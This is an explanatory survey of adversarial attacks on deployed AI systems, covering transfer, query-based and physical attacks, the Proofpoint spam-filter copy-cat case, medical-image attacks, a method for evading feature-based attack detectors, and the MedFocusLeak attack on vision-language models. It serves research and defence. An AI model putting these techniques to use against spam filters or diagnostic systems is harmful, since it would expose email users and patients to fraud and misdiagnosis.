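# Adaptive and transferable adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems

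## How an attacker fools a model it cannot inspect

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The textbook case is a photograph of a dog with faint computed noise added, which people still see as a dog but an image classifier labels as something else. The same idea applies to sound recordings, emails, medical scans and objects in a street. Researchers have produced adversarial examples for deep neural networks since 2014, and in most of the early studies the attacker had full access to the model.

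Products rarely let users inspect the model inside. Someone who uses a spam filter, a driver-assistance camera or a cloud image service sees an answer, perhaps with a score, and sometimes only what the product does next. An attacker with no more access than this has to find a change to the input that fools the model. The methods for doing so differ mainly in what attackers must know beforehand and how many times they must query the target.

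### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of colour values) and returns a score for each possible label. Developers train it with a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and that grows as this probability falls. Training changes the model to make the loss small. An attack leaves the model alone and changes the input to make the loss large:

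$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The condition on the right is the perturbation budget, the most an attacker may change the input. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attack methods, sets $\epsilon$ at 16/255, so each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 16. The budget is a rough way to keep changes too small for a person to notice. Nobody enforces it outside the laboratory, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a wall still has to worry about passers-by noticing it.

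In this form the attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular label $t$ and minimises $\mathcal{L}(f(x'),t)$ under the same budget. Targeted attacks are much harder, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack it refers to.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. This gradient gives the direction and steepness of the change in loss as each colour value increases. An attacker without the parameters needs a substitute for that gradient.

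### What the attacker may know

Security researchers call the assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and abilities the threat model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's answers. But "black-box" covers very different situations. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target before the real attempt, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has.

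| What the attacker sees | A typical situation | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A model anyone can download | Follow the gradient directly |
| Scores for every label | A model with few labels, or one running encrypted on the attacker's own machine | Estimate the gradient from scores, or search at random |
| Scores for the top few labels | Commercial image-recognition services | Variants of the score-based methods |
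| The label only | A face matcher that returns match or no match | Search along the decision boundary |
| Nothing before the real attempt | A malware scanner on the victim's computer | Transfer from another model |

Researchers have largely overlooked some realistic attack settings. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed specifically for services that return the top few scores, although this is the most common arrangement among commercial services. They also found little work on attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. An outsider who can collect pictures from the internet but has never seen the company's training set is probably usually in this position.

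An attacker can also supply input less directly than by querying a service, for example by standing in front of a system's camera. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, counts access to the physical place where a system collects its data as a form of access to the model.

### Transfer attacks

An attacker who gets no answers from the target can still develop an attack on a surrogate, a different model whose parameters and gradients the attacker has full access to. The attacker makes an adversarial example for the surrogate and presents it to the target, hoping it will fool the target too. The tendency of examples made on one model to fool another is called transferability.

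The basic recipe takes repeated small steps uphill on the surrogate's loss. With $f'$ for the surrogate and $x_k$ for the image after $k$ steps, each step is

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f'(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The operator $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any change that exceeds the budget. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6/255, so a value that moves in the same direction at every step changes by the full budget of 16/255.

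Simply making adversarial examples on a surrogate model and reusing them on the target works badly. In a benchmark of 1,000 images, examples made in ten small steps on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fooled that network 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, only 7.5% of the time. Examples made in a single large step fooled ResNet-50 less often (49.2%) but the other two models more often. The ten-step examples had overfitted to ResNet-50 by exploiting quirks that the other networks do not share.

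Most research on transfer is about how to prevent this. One method is momentum: the attacker adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones, which averages out directions peculiar to one step. Another is to transform the image at random before computing each gradient, for example by resizing and padding it, so that only changes that work on many versions survive. A third is to attack an ensemble of several surrogates at once and keep the changes that raise the loss across them. The success rates below are model-level, meaning the share of images that the model alone mislabeled.

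| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin (another transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Momentum, four convolutional surrogates, VGG-16 among them | 99.4% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 65.3% |
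| OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

*Source: Wang and colleagues. ResNet-50 is the only surrogate except in the fifth row.*

The rise from 7.5% to 90.6% on the same transformer, with the same surrogate and budget, means that older transfer results are no longer reassuring. However, methods that average over many transformed copies do far more computation per step. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing attacks at equal running time, because an attacker with a deadline cares about hours rather than steps, and doing so reversed the ranking of two attacks. On a network that its developers had trained on adversarial examples, every row of the table except the last scores between 39% and 44%. Much of that may be ordinary error, because the benchmark's formula counts any wrong label, including labels the network would have got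 wrong without an attack.

Targeted attacks transfer much less successfully than untargeted ones. A method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image made the transformer mislabel 54.3% of images in the untargeted test. In the targeted test, with 300 steps instead of ten, it produced the attacker's chosen label for 4.4%. Among the input-transformation methods, an attack that learns which transformations to combine had the highest targeted success rate against that transformer, at 41.5%, but it reached only 0.2% against the adversarially trained network.

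Two models that share no parameters can make the same mistake, and the usual explanation is that they learned from similar data. Networks that learn to separate the same kinds of picture come to depend on many of the same features, so parts of their decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the answer changes, lie in similar positions. A perturbation that crosses one boundary then often crosses the other. Several findings fit this explanation. Attacks that disturb a surrogate's intermediate features, which tend to be more generic than its final output, can transfer better than attacks on the output alone. Attacks succeed less often when the surrogate's training data overlap less with the target's, though a mismatched surrogate still helps somewhat because it has learned some features common to pictures in general. The explanation does not predict how often an example will transfer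 between a given pair of models.

The attacker can improve the odds by choosing a surrogate close to the target. According to MITRE, organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it further on their own data, and their engineers' papers and blog posts may reveal which one. But an attacker who can observe only the surrogate cannot reliably tell when to stop running the attack. Suya and colleagues found that success on the local models reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target was still low. One attack went from under 20% to nearly 80% on the target because they ran it for longer. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the surrogate's loss kept rising.

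### Query-based attacks

If the target answers queries, the attacker can measure its behaviour directly. A query-based attack sends inputs to the target and chooses each next input from the answers so far. (This does not make it an "adaptive" attack, a term that researchers keep for attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they face.)

Suppose the service returns a score for every label. The attacker computes a loss $\ell$ from those scores, often a margin: the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others, which turns negative once the attack has succeeded. To find out how one colour value affects the loss, it is enough to nudge that value up and down by a small amount $h$ and compare. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the estimate in this form, where $e_i$ is a vector that changes value number $i$ and nothing else:

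$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{\ell(x+he_i)-\ell(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

The method is accurate but takes many queries. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At two queries per value, one complete gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. At ten queries a second, the first step alone would take more than eight hours. Chen and colleagues, who introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in *ZOO* (2017), avoided estimating the complete gradient before changing the image. Their algorithm picks one value, uses two queries to measure its effect, updates it and goes on to the next. Even so, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that targeted attacks of this type needed on the order of millions of queries against a classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

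Their remedy was to change all the values at once, in random directions. The attacker draws $n$ random patterns $u_1,\dots,u_n$, each as large as the image, and for each one compares a small step forwards with a small step backwards:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\ell(x+\mu u_j)-\ell(x-\mu u_j)}{2\mu}\,u_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the step. Patterns that raise the loss get a positive weight in the sum and patterns that lower it get a negative weight, so on average the sum points in a direction that increases the loss. With 50 pairs, each estimate takes 100 queries, about a three-thousandth of the number needed for the complete gradient. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), a paper on attacks against text classifiers, gives a one-sided version that compares each pattern with the unshifted input and so needs only 51 queries.

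Using fewer queries makes the gradient estimate much noisier. Fifty random directions span at most 50 of the 150,528 dimensions, so on average they capture about 0.03% of the gradient's squared length, and the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. But it still points slightly uphill, and with the queries needed for one exact gradient, the attacker can take some 3,000 such steps, each from a slightly better position than the last.

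Other attacks do not use the gradient. The Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if the score improves. Suya and colleagues rank it among the strongest score-based attacks under a fixed query budget. In one of their experiments, it succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries, less than 1% of the number needed to compute a single exact gradient at 224×224.

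An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure a slope, because nearly every small change to an image leaves its label unchanged. The label changes at the decision boundary, so the attacker searches there. A targeted attack can start from a picture of the target class, which already gets the desired label. The attacker blends it towards the original image, the one to be misclassified, using binary search to find the point where the label is about to flip. The attacker then queries slightly altered copies of this borderline image and averages the changes that keep the desired label, which gives a direction away from the boundary and into the target class. Taking a step in that direction and blending towards the original again produces a borderline image closer to the original. The attacker repeats this until the remaining difference fits the perturbation budget.

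*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes a way to estimate a score from labels by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the label stays the same. The paper also reports the first targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service. At the time, the service returned at most ten labels per image, its scores had no clear meaning, and there was no published list of its possible labels.

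Withholding scores makes a model harder to attack, though an attacker who can make more queries can partly overcome this protection. Suya and colleagues found that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that see every score succeed almost always. They also built an attack that uses only the top score. It beat the earlier attack for that setting but still mostly did worse than a label-only attack, which ignores the score. Since extra information cannot make an attacker weaker, this suggests a gap in the attack methods, and a company should not treat it as evidence that revealing the top score is safe. Query limits, fees and the risk of detection also constrain attackers. For example, a service can look for thousands of near-copies of one picture.

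### Starting from a transferred example

An attacker who has both a surrogate and some queries to the target can combine them. In the simplest hybrid, the attacker makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and tries it on the target. If it fails, the attacker sends more queries, starting from that example, because even a failed transfer has usually moved the image some way towards the target's decision boundary.

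Suya and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had four surrogates. The Square Attack alone needed an average of 2,317 queries per image. A published method that uses the surrogates to choose its search directions averaged 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Trying transfer first, then using the Square Attack on the images that had not transferred, averaged 117 and succeeded on every image. That average combines images that transferred, which needed almost no queries, with the rest, which needed considerably more. If the surrogates were less like the target, fewer images would transfer and the attacker would save fewer queries.

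A surrogate can also guide the search itself. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shifts each colour channel of a pixel up or down by the full perturbation budget and uses the target's scores to choose which combination to keep. Three channels give eight combinations, so one pass over a 32×32 image takes 8,192 queries, and one over a 224×224 image would take 401,408. The order of the pixels therefore matters a great deal, and the attack starts with those where the surrogate's gradients are steepest.

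Queries can also improve the surrogate. The attacker can train it on the target's answers or, if it is an ensemble, give more weight to the members that agree with the target. This is called model extraction when it produces a working copy of the target. Extraction can take a very large number of queries when the attacker starts without data. DisGUIDE, one such method, used at least four million on models for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images with ten labels. The attacker can then test attacks on the copy without querying the target, so the target's owner doesn't see them.

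### Physical attacks and changing conditions

All of this assumes that the attacker controls every value the model receives. An attacker who uses a sticker or printed poster does not, because the camera's image also depends on the viewing angle, the distance and the lighting. A pattern tuned to one exact set of pixel values tends to fail when any of these changes slightly.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) builds the variation into the optimisation problem. In place of the loss on one image, the attacker maximises the average loss over a whole distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations:

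$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(T(x+\delta)),y)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration and $T$ is one random set of conditions, such as a 20-degree rotation, half the size and dimmer light. At each step the attacker draws a batch of these conditions, applies them in simulation, computes the gradient through each simulated view and updates $\delta$ along the average. The result is usually less effective in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone, but it keeps working as the camera moves. Physical attacks also tend to replace the tight limit on each pixel with a limit on area or on plausible appearance, because a change of a few colour steps would be lost in printing and photographing.

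The computation resembles the random resizing and padding that transfer attacks use to approximate unknown models, but here the transformations approximate unknown conditions. One of the targeted attacks that Wang and colleagues compare serves both purposes. It pastes the image onto a random three-dimensional object and renders it from a random viewpoint under random lighting. They tested it only on digital images, where it produced the chosen label on VGG-16 for 21.3% of images.

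EOT does not require white-box access. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), an earlier version of the work by Ilyas and colleagues, combined it with gradients estimated from queries and described the results as the first robust black-box adversarial examples. Each additional view requires more queries, so if a step takes 100 queries for one view, it takes 1,000 for ten. The attack also depends on which conditions are simulated. If the simulation omits rain, motion blur or a particular camera's colour correction, the pattern is not optimised to withstand it.

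### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019, Proofpoint's Email Protection, a product that screens companies' incoming email, wrote numerical spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that travel with an email. Anyone who could collect emails with their headers therefore had inputs paired with scores, the same data a query-based attacker tries to obtain.

Will Pearce and Nick Landers, whom MITRE's case studies page credits with the report, used such pairs to train a copy of the filter's scoring model. They searched offline for text that the copy scored well, then wrote emails that received good scores from the real system. This was a transfer attack using a surrogate built for a specific target. An email must still do what its sender wants after the attacker changes it, but the changes are not limited by a pixel budget.

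DerbyCon's *42* (2019), a security conference talk given on 7 September, is the public presentation linked to the case. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), a vulnerability record the US standards agency published the following March, describes how leaked scores let an outsider build a "copy-cat" model and craft emails that score well.

Proofpoint disputed the importance of the finding. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. The company wrote that the copied engine dealt with spam and did not detect malware, and that the leaked number was an interim score the product did not use directly to block anything. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. According to AVID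 (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, however, the researchers bypassed the live system, and the product labels a message as spam when its overall score is low.

Neither of the two accounts disputes that the researchers could obtain favourable scores from the real scoring engine, which means the attack succeeded against the model. They differ on whether malicious emails then got past the rest of the product and reached inboxes, which would mean it also succeeded against the system. The NIST record describes only "a goal of delivering malicious emails", and none of the three sources gives a count of messages delivered.

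Proofpoint told customers to turn on a check that rejects mail for recipients who do not exist. Without it, such mail could reach the customer's own server and return to the sender as a bounce message that included the scores. Customers could also stop the product from writing the scores into headers, which the company said would not weaken filtering. Both measures cut off the supply of new training pairs but do not affect a copy that someone has already trained. Against such copies, the company relied on its frequent updates and its second engine. MITRE says more generally that the work an attacker does offline with a surrogate is difficult to prevent.

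Attackers of real products also use domain knowledge and weaknesses in the steps around the model, neither of which appears in the formulas. Domain knowledge is what people in a field know about its inputs, such as which variations in a scan a doctor would consider normal, which marks on a road look like wear, and which sounds a listener ignores. It narrows an enormous search to a few changes that are plausible and likely to matter, and it can replace a perturbation budget that has little meaning outside the laboratory. A perception pipeline runs from the sensor through signal processing and resizing to the model, and often on to tracking and memory. If a step before the model discards information predictably, an attacker can exploit it so that the model receives an input quite different from what a person saw. This requires no gradients and very few queries. Later steps can also hinder the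 attacker. For example, a tracker may drop an object that the model reported in only one frame.

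## Medical images

Developers have trained classifiers to detect disease in X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can describe a scan and draft a report on it. An attacker wants the model to give a wrong diagnosis for an image that still looks normal to a doctor. An attacker with medical knowledge knows which parts of the image a doctor will examine and which hardly matter for the diagnosis.

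### How medical images differ from ordinary photographs

Hospitals take most images with a fixed position and exposure. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that an attack on such an image, unlike one on a self-driving car, does not have to survive changes in lighting and viewpoint. An attacker who can edit the image file does not need EOT and can tune the noise to the exact pixel values.

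Specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis. If an attacker alters only borderline images, a reviewer may find the model's wrong answer defensible and will struggle to prove that anyone interfered. A diagnostic model is also most useful in borderline cases.

A narrow range of colours makes adversarial noise harder to hide, because noise that disappears in a colourful photograph can stand out on smooth grey. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) applied the same amount of noise to three kinds of medical image and compared the results by eye. Noise limited to about 2.5 colour steps out of 255 was subtle but visible on chest X-rays, and almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and stained tissue.

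Many scans also contain large areas with no diagnostic content, such as the black border around the body in a CT slice. The model still receives those pixels, so an attacker can change them and leave the diseased area intact. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) based an attack on this idea in *When Background Matters*. They expect it to work less well on tissue slides, which have little background.

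Fine texture may help the attacker too. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) mapped the pixels where a small change most affects the model's output. These sensitive areas were much larger in some medical images than in ordinary photographs. They suggest that rich biological texture is the reason.

Medical developers rarely train a network from scratch. They usually take one already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet and continue training it on medical images. An attacker can download the same network and build a surrogate from it.

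### Billing fraud and the first experiments

Finlayson and colleagues combined an experiment with an argument about financial incentives. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers there pay according to diagnosis codes, and some doctors and hospitals choose codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. The researchers expected insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some treatments. Anyone who profits from the treatment would then have a reason to alter the image.

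One of their examples is based on the case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer checked every skin image with a classifier, a doctor like this could add noise to the images so that the classifier confirmed the need for surgery. Conversely, an insurer might alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for operations. A drug company could alter the scans used to measure tumours in a clinical trial.

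A simpler fraud would be to submit a real image of a different patient who is sick. Finlayson and colleagues answer that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for images that someone has submitted before. An image altered with adversarial noise keeps the patient's distinctive features, so it passes both checks. All these scenarios were hypothetical, and the paper reports no actual case. Some of the same researchers wrote about the subject again in *Science* in 2019.

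The researchers trained three classifiers, one each to detect diabetic damage to the retina, a collapsed lung, and the skin cancer melanoma. They then attacked each classifier with faint noise and with a visible patch that works on any image. The figures below are the share of images each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Images given to the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
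| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint noise, transferred from a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred from a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image of the wrong class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

*Source: Finlayson and colleagues.*

The last row is a control, in which pasting part of a convincing real image over the original did far less damage than the adversarial patch. Covering up part of the picture therefore explains little of the patch's effect.

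The transfer results assume an attacker with three advantages that an outsider would seldom have together. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target and started from the same kind of ImageNet-pretrained network. According to Bortsova and colleagues, every study of black-box attacks on medical models before theirs, including this one, also gave the surrogate the target's training data.

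### Detecting attacks from a model's internal features

Ma and colleagues measured how small a change is enough to fool medical classifiers. With full access to the model, the strongest attacks reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images while changing pixel values by at most one colour step. Models that had to choose among more diagnoses were easier to fool. With changes limited to 0.3 colour steps, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 16.3% on a two-way chest X-ray task and 3.0% on a four-way task. Changes of less than one step are mainly of theoretical interest, since an 8-bit image file stores only whole colour steps and would round them away.

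They conclude that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, for which they cite budgets above eight colour steps. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the figure for natural images comes from targeted attacks, which are harder than flipping a two-way diagnosis. As more direct evidence, they plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose far more steeply around medical images than around natural ones. They attribute this mainly to using very large networks, designed for complex collections of photographs, on fairly simple medical tasks.

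The same study found that attacks on medical images were unusually easy to detect. A classifier turns an image into a long list of numbers, its internal features, before it gives an answer. One of the detectors, which uses a measure called kernel density, checks whether those features lie close to the features of clean images with the same predicted label. For an image $x$ with features $z(x)$, and a set $X_k$ of clean training images of class $k$, it computes

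$$\mathrm{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each clean image adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are close to those of $x$ and almost 0 if they are far. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how near the features must be to count as close. A low sum marks $x$ as an outlier.

Ma and colleagues scored the detectors by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The kernel-density detector scored above 0.99 against all four attacks on all three kinds of image, whereas detectors of this type often score below 0.8 against some of the same attacks on natural images. A second detector, trained on examples of only one attack, recognised the other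 three perfectly.

The paper's explanation is that medical images produce simple internal features, which often cover only a small part of the network's feature map. Adversarial noise stands out because it spreads activity into regions unrelated to the disease. The same disturbance is harder to notice in a natural image, whose features already cover most of the map.

Yao and colleagues replied in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They agreed that ordinary attacks on medical images produce outliers, and explained why. An attack that only tries to increase the classifier's loss keeps pushing the image's features in one fixed direction, across the decision boundary and past the clean images of the other class, into a region with no clean images. The detector recognises this overshoot, but the attacker doesn't need it to cause a wrong diagnosis.

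Their method adds a second goal to the attack, which in simplified form is

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)+\lambda\sum_{l}\log p_l\big(z_l(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $z_l(x')$ stands for the features at layer $l$, and $p_l$ is a statistical model of clean images' features at that layer. The first term pushes the image towards a wrong diagnosis. The second penalises features that would be unusual for a clean image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. "Hierarchical" refers to the sum over layers, which matters because a detector may examine any of them.

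A fixed detector fails against this attack because it learned to distinguish clean images from attacks that were not designed to evade detection. Once the attacker moves an image's features in among those of clean images, the detector can no longer tell them apart. The attacker needs clean images and the classifier's features, but not the detector. Yao and colleagues tested the method on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and reported that it evaded a range of detectors more easily than competing attacks did. They also argue that the sensitivity Ma and colleagues had found helps the attacker, since features that change easily are easier to move to a chosen place.

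One detector's success against four attacks was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because none of the attacks was designed to account for the model's internal features. Detectors for natural images have also failed against attacks designed to evade them. An attacker without access to the target model still has a harder task than a white-box attacker, because features that look normal in a surrogate model may not look normal in the target.

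### Shared pre-training and transfer

Bortsova and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains when developers start with a network pretrained on ImageNet, as is common. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays and cancer spread in lymph node tissue. Some copies started with ImageNet weights and others with random ones. The attacker could not query the target, and the budget was the 2.5 colour steps mentioned above.

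The scores below are the target model's AUC, which here is the probability that the model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. A lower AUC means a more successful attack, and an AUC of 0 means the model ranks every healthy image above every diseased one.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
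| Same architecture, both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both random start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, pre-trained target, random-start surrogate | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different architectures, both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, both random start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

*Source: Bortsova and colleagues, averaged over two attacks and two target architectures.*

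On retinal photographs, sharing the target's pre-training helped the attacker more than sharing its architecture. Attacks made with a surrogate that had the same pre-training but a different architecture reduced the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.24, while those made with a surrogate that had the same architecture but random initial weights reduced it only to 0.80. This is probably because both pre-trained networks keep many of the features they learned from ImageNet.

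Pre-training increased transfer less on chest X-rays than on retinal images, and reduced it on tissue slides. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that this matched how much the models benefited from pre-training, which was a lot for retinal images, a little for X-rays and not at all for tissue slides. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and pre-training also increased transfer on tissue slides in a second experiment with much smaller training sets.

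They also checked that ordinary image damage did not cause these results by shuffling each noise pattern so that the same values fell on different pixels. At this budget, the shuffled noise changed the AUC by at most 0.01.

Private training data gave some protection. When the surrogate had the target's architecture but was trained on images from different patients, attacks were substantially less effective on all three kinds of image, even though both sets of patients came from the same collection. When the architecture also differed, using different patients' images substantially weakened the attacks further only for retinal photographs.

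Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers avoid relying entirely on standard networks and public data, and that they disclose less about their designs. Both recommendations have drawbacks. Pre-training raised the clean AUC for retinal disease from 0.86 to 0.94, an improvement that would affect patients more often than an attack would. Secrecy conflicts with the publication and peer review that Finlayson and colleagues consider important for approving medical products. Developers can also train models on adversarial examples, and *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) includes a benchmark of medical models trained this way. But this training can lower accuracy on ordinary images, so a hospital might have to accept more everyday errors to protect against rare attacks.

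### MedFocusLeak

MedFocusLeak, an attack by Ghosh and colleagues, applies these ideas to vision-language models. It generates the noise using surrogate models and leaves the diagnostic part of the image unchanged.

First, a segmentation model called MedSAM outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis. The attack then selects the ten largest square patches it can find in the remaining background and changes only those.

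Next, the attacker needs a false diagnosis to aim for. A version of GPT-4 makes a few small edits to the correct findings, such as replacing "mild" with "moderate", so that the text remains plausible for the same kind of scan. The attacker writes this text on a blank white image and refines the image and the wording together to produce the target picture.

The noise then has to make a surrogate model encode the background patches similarly to the target picture. The four surrogates are versions of CLIP, a network trained to turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are close together when the picture and caption match. Many vision-language models process images with similar encoders, which is why the noise may transfer to them. Work on general-purpose models uses the same approach.

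On its own, this would leave the lesion in full view of the model. Ghosh and colleagues therefore add a term based on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the model's processing of the text. With $M$ for a mask that is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, and $E$ for a surrogate's encoder, the whole problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[-\cos\big(E(\tau(x+M\odot\delta)),\,E(\tau(x_{\text{target}}))\big)\Big]+\lambda\big(\log A_{\text{lesion}}-\log A_{\text{background}}\big)$$

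with no pixel changing by more than $\epsilon$. The first part compares random crops $\tau$ of the altered image with crops of the target picture and rewards similarity. In the second part, $A_{\text{lesion}}$ and $A_{\text{background}}$ are the total attention on the diagnostic region and on the altered background. If 80% of the attention falls on the lesion and 20% on the background, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.39. At an even split it is 0, and if the proportions reverse it is −1.39. Minimising it thus moves attention away from the lesion. The paper takes these weights from a layer that combines image and text, but CLIP encodes the two separately, and the paper does not name the model that supplies the layer.

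Ghosh and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images from public collections, with a budget of 16/255. The targets included the 2025 commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the medical models BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1. A language model rated each attack from 0 to 1 on how far it changed the diagnosis in a plausible way. The table gives the range of average ratings across six kinds of image, from X-rays to ultrasound.

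| Target model | MedFocusLeak | Best of five earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B (open, general) | 0.73–0.87 | 0.63–0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open, general) | 0.71–0.83 | 0.63–0.73 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.29–0.93 | 0.22–0.87 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.35–0.44 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36–0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.45–0.51 | 0.37–0.43 |

*Source: Ghosh and colleagues. The paper labels its GPT-5 results for ultrasound "predicted".*

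In a separate comparison, adding the attention term raised the score from 0.27 to 0.46 on Gemini, from 0.55 to 0.74 on Qwen, and from 0.30 to 0.39 on MedVLM-R1.

Training on medical data did not consistently protect models. BioMedLlama-Vision was the most affected model on MRI scans, with a score of 0.93, and the least affected on mammograms, with 0.29. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models that reason step by step resist attacks better, since MedVLM-R1 and Gemini had low scores. But the models also differ in size, training and image encoder, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

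### How strong the evidence for MedFocusLeak is

These scores are average ratings, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The instructions to the judge define 0.2 to 0.3 as a failed attack with no meaningful change in the diagnosis, and 0.4 to 0.6 as partial or ambiguous. The attention term therefore raised the average on Gemini from the failed range to the ambiguous one. An average of 0.46 could mean that about half the attacks worked completely and the rest failed, or that nearly all of them caused minor changes.

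The judge compared the model's answer to the altered image with its answer to the clean image. If the answer to the clean image was already wrong, a correct answer to the altered image could earn a high rating. The judge and the model that wrote the false findings were both versions of GPT-4. The tests also lack the control that Bortsova and colleagues used, shuffled noise of the same strength, which would show how much the answers change when an image is merely damaged.

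Some of the comparisons with earlier attacks are unreliable. The paper combines the judge's rating with a measure of image similarity. According to the text, this combined score nearly doubled on GPT-5, from 0.225 for the best earlier attack to 0.408, but the paper's table lists an earlier attack at 0.33. The combined score is defined as a geometric mean, which would be 0.82 for InternVL, but the table gives 0.67, the product of the rating and the similarity measure. The judge's ratings alone avoid these problems, and on GPT-5 they show a smaller improvement of 0.06 to 0.10.

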